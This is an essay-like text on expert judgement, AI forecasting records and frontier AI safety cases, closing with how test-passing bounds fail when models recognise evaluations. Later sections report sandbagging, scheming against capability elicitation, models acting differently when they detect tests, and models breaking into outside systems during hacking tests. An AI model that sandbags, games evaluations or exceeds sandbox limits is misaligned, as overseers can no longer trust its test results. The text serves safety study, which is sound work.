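Some experts do judge well without a formula. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. After spending several years trying to find out where they disagreed, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn its regularities. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test does, meet both conditions. People who pick shares do not, because past prices offer so little to learn from.

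Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the physician felt the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, and so infected them.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. As with Walton's critical questions, anyone can ask whether an expert meets the two conditions, but answering takes some knowledge of the field. A layperson might easily have thought the physician's record was excellent feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the conditions, since people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had anything to learn from.

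### Teaching a general rule

If people reason only with rules tied to particular subjects, teaching them an abstract rule should do little to improve their reasoning. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested this prediction with the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from.

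In one of their problems, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and wins on the right-hand one. An old man who has played them for years says the right-hand machine is the worse one, but Keith decides he is wrong. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man. Other problems are about measurable things, such as car repairs, or about personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college.

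Some participants read four pages about the law of large numbers, illustrated with an urn of red and blue gumballs. Others saw three worked examples about measurable things. Both kinds of training led people to use statistical reasoning more often and better. Those who saw only the examples improved as much on other kinds of problem as on the kind they had studied.

But the trained groups read in the test booklet that the law might help with many of the problems, so they didn't have to notice this for themselves. A further experiment is more convincing because the researchers didn't mention statistics. They telephoned students from a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport, and asked questions such as why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does less well the next season. (An outstanding first season is partly luck.) The course still improved the answers. However,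 Fong and Nisbett reported in 1991 that after two weeks people had lost some of their improvement in subjects other than the one they had trained on, though they still did better than untrained people.

Applying the law of large numbers well also takes domain knowledge. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine exploring a remote island. When told that one sample of a new element conducted electricity, people concluded that nearly all of it would, but when told that one member of a local tribe was obese, they drew a much weaker conclusion about the rest of the tribe. This is the same puzzle as bismuth and wax, and people with no training in philosophy solved it using their beliefs about how much elements and human bodies vary.

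Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared postgraduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday events, but training in chemistry did not improve it. This may be because chemists can usually rely on one pure sample to behave like the next, so they get little practice in thinking about variation. People seem able to learn a general rule from a particular subject, provided they have to keep using the rule in that subject.

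### McPeck and Ennis

Philosophers of education have had a similar debate. In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), John McPeck argued that there is no general skill of critical thinking to teach. He reasoned that thinking is always about something and that what counts as a good reason differs between subjects such as history and physics, so students learn to judge arguments in a subject by learning the subject. His first point proves little, since people always read some particular text and literacy is still a general skill. His second point, about good reasons, is stronger and owes something to Toulmin.

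Robert Ennis, who had helped design widely used tests of critical thinking, replied in *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1989) that the debate mixed up several claims. Experiments can test whether skills learned in one subject transfer to another, but it is a philosophical question whether subjects differ in their standards for good reasons. Ennis thought that many standards are shared. In almost any subject, for example, a conflict of interest makes a source less credible. McPeck answered that principles this general are too obvious to be much use, and that what people usually lack is knowledge of the subject.

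The experiments on statistical training count against McPeck's view of transfer, and Keith's case shows that the law of large numbers is not obvious to everyone. But the experiments don't show that a general course is the best way to teach reasoning. In *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, Philip Abrami and colleagues (2008) combined 117 studies and sorted the courses using Ennis's classification. Students who learned general principles separately alongside a subject improved by 0.94 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.38 for those who learned general principles alone and 0.09 for those who learned a subject without the principles being made explicit. The differences were much smaller in a larger 2015 review, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither review supports leaving out the general principles.

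### Forecasting AI

Forecasts of AI progress offer a recent test, because superforecasters and AI researchers answered the same questions. Superforecasters have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They rely on general habits such as looking up how often similar things have happened and revising their estimates in small steps. AI researchers know more about the subject but usually have less practice in forecasting.

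In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored about eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

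AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

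Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, and so had something to gain from this verdict, but also reported getting several forecasts wrong. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94 per cent by September. One cause of the errors was purely mathematical. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but Todd had been expecting something more like 10 to 12. Another cause was doubt that a recent acceleration would last. Correcting both improved Todd's forecasts, so a general lesson about curves and a specific one about AI each helped.

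Other scored forecasts complicate the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

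In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology tend to expect a lot from it, in which case some of the AI experts' advantage came from enthusiasm rather than knowledge.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But the result fits what Meehl found, and so does a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience of AI, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they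 expected 62 per cent and the result was 82. Some of them had ignored the trend. Others had used their knowledge of the industry to argue that companies would be reluctant to publish scores that made their models look dangerous, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Some specialists predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with a detailed scenario they had helped write. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

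Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI in forecasting, their own field. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they expected AI to beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline by 2028, while the median expert answered 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents had probably matched that baseline by July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the baseline is two years out of date. This matters for who forecasts best now, but the original question used the same baseline, so the superforecasters' answer to it still looks closest.

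A general rule can sometimes expose bad forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer. Carlini could therefore tell that the group was overconfident without knowing anything about the future of AI, but could not tell which members were wrong.

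### How much one subject can show

These results are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Faster progress in AI raises scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together, and company revenue with them, so a group that expects slow progress will miss on all of them at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions give as much information about a group's average error as

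n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would. With forty questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The period matters as well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey of 352 AI experts, and at first sight their forecasts seemed "just right". Had progress stalled in 2025, the superforecasters' caution would have looked like wisdom.

Success in one part of a subject may not carry over to another part either. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's capabilities well, largely by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, have a much worse record on the politics and culture around AI. The AI forecasts therefore give some reason to listen to AI researchers about the next few years of AI capabilities, but they are poor evidence that specialists in general forecast better than generalists.

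### A division of labour and how to test it

The evidence from medicine, parole and university admissions is much broader, and it suggests using specialists and general rules for different tasks. Specialists should identify which considerations matter, whether each counts for or against the conclusion, and whether the case has a "broken leg", a rare fact that makes the usual prediction unreliable. A fixed procedure should then combine their answers, compare the result with the record of similar cases, and check that the stated probabilities are consistent. If a specialist wants to overrule the result, it makes sense to ask for a written reason and track how often such reasons turn out to be good.

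This is partly an extrapolation, since most of the studies asked people to predict an outcome, not to criticise someone else's argument. A direct test would use several hundred written arguments from about twenty unrelated fields, with conclusions such as that a drug would work or a dam would hold. The outcomes would be known, but not to the reviewers. The experimenters would randomly assign each argument to specialists in its own field or another, and give half of each group a general checklist. In a further group, specialists would only choose and rate the considerations, and a fixed formula would add up the ratings. The experimenters would then take the probability that each reviewer or the formula gave to the argument's conclusion, and score it against what happened.

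If McPeck is right, the checklist should hardly help the outsiders, and specialists should beat them easily in every field. If judging arguments depends mostly on general rules, outsiders with the checklist should come close to the specialists. If Dawes's lesson applies to arguments too, the specialists whose ratings go into a formula should do best. Twenty fields with fifteen arguments each would be a much better test than three hundred arguments about AI, because a single surprise in AI could decide the result.

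## Checking the form of an AI safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in several industries already review safety cases before they let a company operate something dangerous. These reviewers usually know less about the system than the company does, so they would benefit greatly from being able to check the argument by its form.

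### From reactors and oil platforms to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations have required them for British offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a standard diagram format.

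Civil aviation took a different approach to software. Its guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but don't explain why meeting them makes a program safe enough. The computer scientist John Rushby reported that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for it. But such a record is less relevant to new kinds of system, as *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out. A safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, so engineers can write one for a system that has no track record.

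Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are systems of that sort. In August 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. Google DeepMind proposed to use safety cases for its future systems, and Anthropic said safety cases had inspired changes to its safety policy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an early sketch but does not claim that such a case would be sound. The sketch uses an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm.

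### A small argument about hacking

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in hacking uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The danger is that the model could make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

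Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it proxy tasks instead. These are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Reduced to its main steps, the argument is:

1. In tests, the model scored below the apprentice level on the puzzles.
2. So it can't reach that level on the puzzles, however an attacker uses it. (Non-deductive)
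3. So it can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level in attacks on real infrastructure. (Non-deductive)
4. So it can't give serious help with any conventional attack. (Non-deductive)
5. So releasing it poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. (Non-deductive)

Even the first line assumes that the testers recorded the results correctly, though a second reviewer can check that fairly easily.

Step 2 fails if an attacker can get better performance from the model than the testers did. Better prompts, extra software tools and further training can all raise a model's score greatly. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024 but plausible for later ones.

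Step 3 fails if the puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks. Step 4 relies on tests of the easiest scenarios and assumes that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. But an AI system may find something easy that people find hard. Step 5 leaves out new kinds of attack. The template has the developer watch for these after release and take the model offline if necessary.

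AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* acknowledges that an inability argument weakens as a model's scores approach the danger level. Goemans and colleagues suggest Cybench as one source of puzzles, and by the end of 2025 the best models could already solve most of its tasks. A developer could hardly use this argument for the strongest models now, though it may still suit weaker ones. Arguments that rely on safeguards usually need some claims about inability too.

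### Making every step deductive

Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, compare two short arguments that a system is safe, one because engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified and the other because pigs can fly. As with the full moon and the bank, an extra premise would make even the second argument valid. But someone who knows the system can investigate the premise that the first one needs, which is that the engineers identified every hazard that matters.

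Safety engineers call an added premise of this sort a side-claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a method of writing safety cases that relies heavily on side-claims. They allow non-deductive steps in early drafts but want every reasoning step in the finished case to be deductive, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Until an engineer finds the right side-claim, software can insert a placeholder that amounts to "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

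This applies the deductivist's repair to engineering. Rushby had earlier written that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. He regretted Toulmin's influence on safety engineers because Toulmin gave up what Rushby regards as the hallmark of logic, the separation of reasoning from subject matter.

The step from a measurement to a claim can't be fully deductive, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat it differently. They ask how much more likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false. One measure they discuss is

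(P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not-C))

which is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose that a model with no talent for hacking has a 95 per cent chance of failing the puzzles. If a talented model would also fail half the time, because the testers are bad at prompting it, the measure is only 0.31. If more careful testing reduces that chance to 5 per cent, it rises to 0.90. The formula works in any subject, but it takes someone who knows about testing AI models to judge whether 50 or 5 per cent is closer to the truth. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" and "low" to numbers here.

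*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template. Its standard for a good argument is natural language deductivism, which requires every deductive step to be valid and every inductive step to pass a preset threshold of probability or credibility. The deductive steps use only two rules, one that combines separate claims into a single claim and one that infers B from A and "if A then B".

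Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with the part of the template about new kinds of attack. Suppose the developer will detect any such attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the model offline within another. With the side-claim that there will be no delay between these stages, it follows that the model will be offline within seven days.

Anyone can check this deduction, and making the side-claim explicit invites a reviewer to ask about delays. But a reviewer can't learn from the form of the argument that attackers have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, or that executives may be reluctant to switch off a profitable product.

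According to Barrett and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 also doesn't specify how weighty the evidence must be, presumably because that depends on the system and how dangerous it is. People who know the case have to set the threshold.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose that a safety case has ten independent premises and that each is 95 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is

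0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The system could still be safe if one of the premises were false, so 0.60 isn't the probability that it is safe. But this argument alone gives a reviewer no reason to be more than 60 per cent sure that it is.

If the premises aren't independent, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0.50, when no two are ever false together, to 0.95, when they are always true or false together. Assurance 2.0 has a cautious method that adds up the doubts, giving the lowest figure, 0.50. Barrett and colleagues list independence among this method's assumptions, but the lower limit holds without it.

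They tried both methods on the seven-day argument, which has seven uncertain elements: the evidence for each of the three stages, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and the side-claim about delays. For illustration, they assigned strengths of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for detection, revision and shutdown. With the side-claims included, multiplying gave a confidence of 0.2, and adding up the doubts gave a confidence below zero, which they treated as zero. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they would have needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each element. The argument was a small part of the whole case, and they doubted that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future.

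Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a case with 15 to 25 premises of "high" confidence might deserve "medium" confidence overall. In one exercise they treat "high" as 95 per cent. On that scale, the chance that all the premises are true would be 46 per cent with 15 premises and 28 per cent with 25, so "medium" seems generous.

These methods also give lower confidence to more thorough safety cases. If an engineer writes down a previously unstated assumption, the calculated confidence falls, although the assumption was just as doubtful before. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts raise the result by hand to compensate, but that reintroduces the unaided judgement that the calculation was meant to constrain.

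A second line of argument can help. If two independent arguments each have a 60 per cent chance of having only true premises, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them does. In practice, though, the arguments may not be independent, because both may rely on the same assumption, such as that the model wasn't sandbagging.

### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist and futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and revised its own, for up to five rounds. This is a version of the Delphi method, which forecasters normally use with people.

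The panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. But a panel can be well calibrated just by staying close to the average, without being good at predicting which events will happen.

The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including the worries that developers have reasons not to shut a model down and that attackers have better training data than testers. It put the eighth, that a model would scheme to defeat the testers' attempts to draw out its full ability through training, at 19 per cent. If the eight were independent, the chance that none holds would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could deal with most of these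 problems by working further on the case.

Repeating the exercise ten times gave nearly the same answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. However, fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and repeating the exercise would not reveal them. Similarly, forty related forecasts about AI can amount to only a couple of independent ones.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates uncertainty from disbelief, or something similar. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the two altered the inventors' own examples and found that all twelve methods could give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods needed more validation before anyone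 relied on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that Assurance 2.0 avoids this problem because engineers check the logic first and the calculation is then very simple. That probably prevents some of the strange results, but the numbers used in the calculation are still mostly guesses. Barrett and colleagues agree with them that the results are better for comparing two versions of an argument than for deciding how much to trust either one.

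### Who can tell whether the side-claims are true

To make the hacking argument deductive, each of its four non-deductive steps needs a side-claim. Different people would have to check them.

| Step | Side-claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| From the test score to the model's limit | The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | People who build AI agents and have full access to the model |
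| From the puzzles to real infrastructure | The puzzles need the skills that real attacks need, and the apprentice level is in the right place | Security specialists, with the help of experiments on apprentices and non-experts |
| From the tested scenarios to all conventional attacks | No untested scenario offers an easier route to serious harm | Security agencies, since some methods of attack are secret |
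| From conventional attacks to all attacks | The developer would notice and stop a new kind of attack before it did unacceptable harm | People who know the monitoring system and the company's managers, and even they only in part |

A logician who knew nothing about computers could notice that each step needs a side-claim, and might even write a rough version of it. Finding out whether the side-claim is true takes domain knowledge, and sometimes an experiment. These side-claims have the same role as the fact about elements in the bismuth argument, except that in a safety case someone has to state and defend them.

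The last row is especially difficult. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess any risk that remains after they answer the known objections. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risk that monitoring will miss an attack nobody has yet imagined.

Goemans and colleagues assume several of the template's side-claims without giving evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together include every possible attack, which is true by definition. Another is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a model might score below its real ability. Both appear the same way in the diagram, but the second could be false, and only someone who knows AI models can see how much more depends on it.

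Checking the form can still expose real mistakes. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence but no argument for the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence consists of monitoring and emergency plans. Even a reader who knows nothing about hacking can see that these could limit the damage from a new kind of attack but can't show that there is no risk of one.

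### The Nimrod and the practitioners

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct. Many of the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years, so they treated the work as a formality.

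Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their authors already believe. The Nimrod's safety case left many of the hazards it listed unresolved, and a careful reader with no engineering training could have asked about those. But recognising that fuel could get to the duct required knowledge of the aircraft.

People who work on safety cases mostly rely on other people to find such problems. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience. All 19 used review by colleagues or outsiders, 12 searched for defeaters and 9 used checklists. One said that their organisation's first systematic search for doubts found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, and that about a dozen were hard to fix.

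Outsiders can be particularly good at finding flaws in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered that it might launch by accident. One person involved thought it had helped that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. The rule "look for reasons why this might be wrong" applies in any field, but reviewers need to understand missiles to apply it to a missile defence system.

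Thirteen of the 19 practitioners viewed calculating confidence as a number negatively, and only one viewed it positively. Some feared that managers would trust a figure with no basis in reality, which would be worse than having no figure. Most of these opinions didn't come from experience, since only two of the practitioners had used such a method on a real system.

In Meehl's studies, formulas usually did at least as well as the clinicians, but those formulas drew on many earlier cases with known outcomes. Nobody has comparable records for safety cases, so the practitioners have a better reason than the clinicians did to distrust the numbers. But their preference for review doesn't prove that it works. Diemert and colleagues recruited the 19 practitioners through their own professional contacts, and one of the 19 thought people relied on peer review too much.

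### Two proposals from 2026

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mainly deductive structure of traditional safety cases doesn't suit AI. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the people who use it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test the model's output against. The paper therefore offers templates that sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and link them to different kinds of reasoning, including deduction, statistics, analogy and inference to the best explanation.

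For example, if a government office wants an AI system to help evaluate bids for contracts, it may have no way to establish which bid is best. The office could instead argue that the AI system is no riskier than the process it replaces. This comparative argument shows that the system is safe only to the extent that the old process was, which perhaps nobody ever checked. It also fails if the AI system makes a new kind of mistake that the comparison missed.

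Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably add "the comparison is fair" as a side-claim and call the step deductive, whereas Lee and colleagues would label it as another kind of reasoning. The risk of error is the same either way, as with Magnus's rule about elements. The labels are useful because they help reviewers remember which questions to ask, much as Walton's schemes do.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and bird-strike tests and the like are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by listing hazards, then remove or reduce each one, record the remaining risk and who accepted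 it, and keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

If the danger is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would have to explain what it did about the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, and which safeguards it added later. That would give reviewers many more facts to examine than a test score does. Lee and colleagues also want developers to keep revising their safety cases, so the two proposals are partly compatible.

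The comparison with aircraft has a weakness, though. Engineers understand fairly well why a shape or material helps an engine survive a bird strike, but AI developers know much less about how a training choice will affect what a model does. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to see whether that worked, so much of the safety case still depends on what passing a test can establish.

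## From passed tests to safe use

Many AI safety cases depend on the inference that a system that did not fail in testing will rarely fail in use. Statisticians have a simple rule for such inferences, which they apply to vaccines, brake pads and software alike. But for an AI model, the rule's result can be wrong by any amount if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### What 3,000 clean tests imply

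Suppose that a system fails on a proportion p of the occasions on which people use it, and that testers try it on n independent occasions of the same sort. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out every failure rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate left is the one for which

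e^(−np) = 0.05

so np is ln 20, or very nearly 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. For 3,000 tests that is 0.1 per cent, which still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure. Whatever the true rate is, testers who follow the rule will state too low a bound at most one time in twenty. To say how probable a failure is, they also need a prior. Laplace treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable before any tests. After n passes, the weight of each rate is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging over all the rates gives the probability that the system fails next time:

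∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2)

After 3,000 passes, this is about 0.033 per cent, or 3,300 failures in ten million uses. It is a third of the upper bound because it is an average, not a limit.

Laplace's prior also implies that, after n tests without a failure, the chance of m further uses without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 3,000 uses are all free of failure is about a half, and for the next ten million it is about 3 in 10,000. The prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and that probability stays at zero however many tests are passed.

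### The argument for aircraft software

Software on airliners has to do far better. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody would expect one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, puts that operating life at 100 million to one billion flights. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion flights without a failure to get the bound down to one in a billion. If each flight lasted an hour, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to complete them.

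Rushby explains a way round this, which comes from Strigini and Povyakalo. Software can fail only if it has a fault. Let c be the engineers' confidence that it has none, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. If c is 0.9, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however many flights there are.

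Engineers seldom know q, so the conservative version of the argument uses the worst value. That value is intermediate, because a large q would probably have caused a failure already and a tiny one probably won't cause any later. If c is 0.9 and the software has completed a tenth of the n flights safely, even the worst q leaves about a 93 per cent chance that it completes the rest safely. Airlines can therefore build trust gradually, with each period of safe flying justifying confidence in a further period about nine times as long.

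The argument depends mostly on c, which engineers get mainly from understanding the design, not from testing. Even with a c of 0.9, regulators who approved ten types of aircraft should expect one to have faulty software.

AI developers can't use this argument for their models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think nobody can currently understand a machine-learning system well enough, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and can't follow its inner workings in detail. If someone is 1 per cent confident that a chatbot has no faults, the formula gives a floor of 1 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler programs that block dangerous actions, since engineers may be able to justify a high c for those. But they admit that in a self-driving car, these programs may themselves need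 AI to detect the road.

### The facts behind the bound

Without a high c, developers have to rely on the tests themselves, and the 3/n rule works only if those tests meet several conditions. One is that the tests resemble actual use. A medical chatbot might pass 3,000 exam questions and then be used by patients who leave out half their symptoms.

The tests must also be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and 30 variations of each, and the variations of each scenario always pass or fail together, the results count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3 per cent. The system must stay the same as well. If a developer gives a model a web browser after testing it, the model with the browser is a new system that has not been tested.

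Testers must also notice failures. If they miss half, the bound doubles. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

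Lastly, the system must not behave differently when it recognises a test. Vaccines and brake pads cannot recognise a test, so nobody has to check them for this. But until 2015, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and behaves as it ordinarily would only when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 tests, it will pass those 2,700 whatever its ordinary failure rate, so they are no evidence about that rate. The other 300 give a bound of 3/300, or 1 per cent, which allows up to 100,000 failures in ten million uses. Testers would need 30,000 tests to get the bound back to 0.1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, and a million passes are compatible with failure in every real use.

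### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it was part of an evaluation. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones.

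If a model's suspicions follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real use, a score of 0.89 means that it can flag 90 per cent of tests only by also flagging about a third of real use. The score is not the percentage of tests it recognises. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in that third of real use, so the bound from 3,000 tests would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

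Smaller models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models on 500 conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance at telling tests from real requests, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this success came from recognizing the format. When the researchers also included test questions in a casual style and real requests in the style of a benchmark, the best score fell to 0.622. Testers may be able to fool such a model by rewriting their questions.

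Both experiments asked models to classify text, so they don't show how often a model recognises a test unprompted. One way to find out is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5 per cent of cases under every condition.

But written reasoning can miss a good deal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal inside six open models that would separate test prompts from real ones. They found one in every model, with scores above 0.7, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no hint of it. The signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. (It may partly reflect format as well, since the test prompts came from a benchmark and the real ones from chats.)

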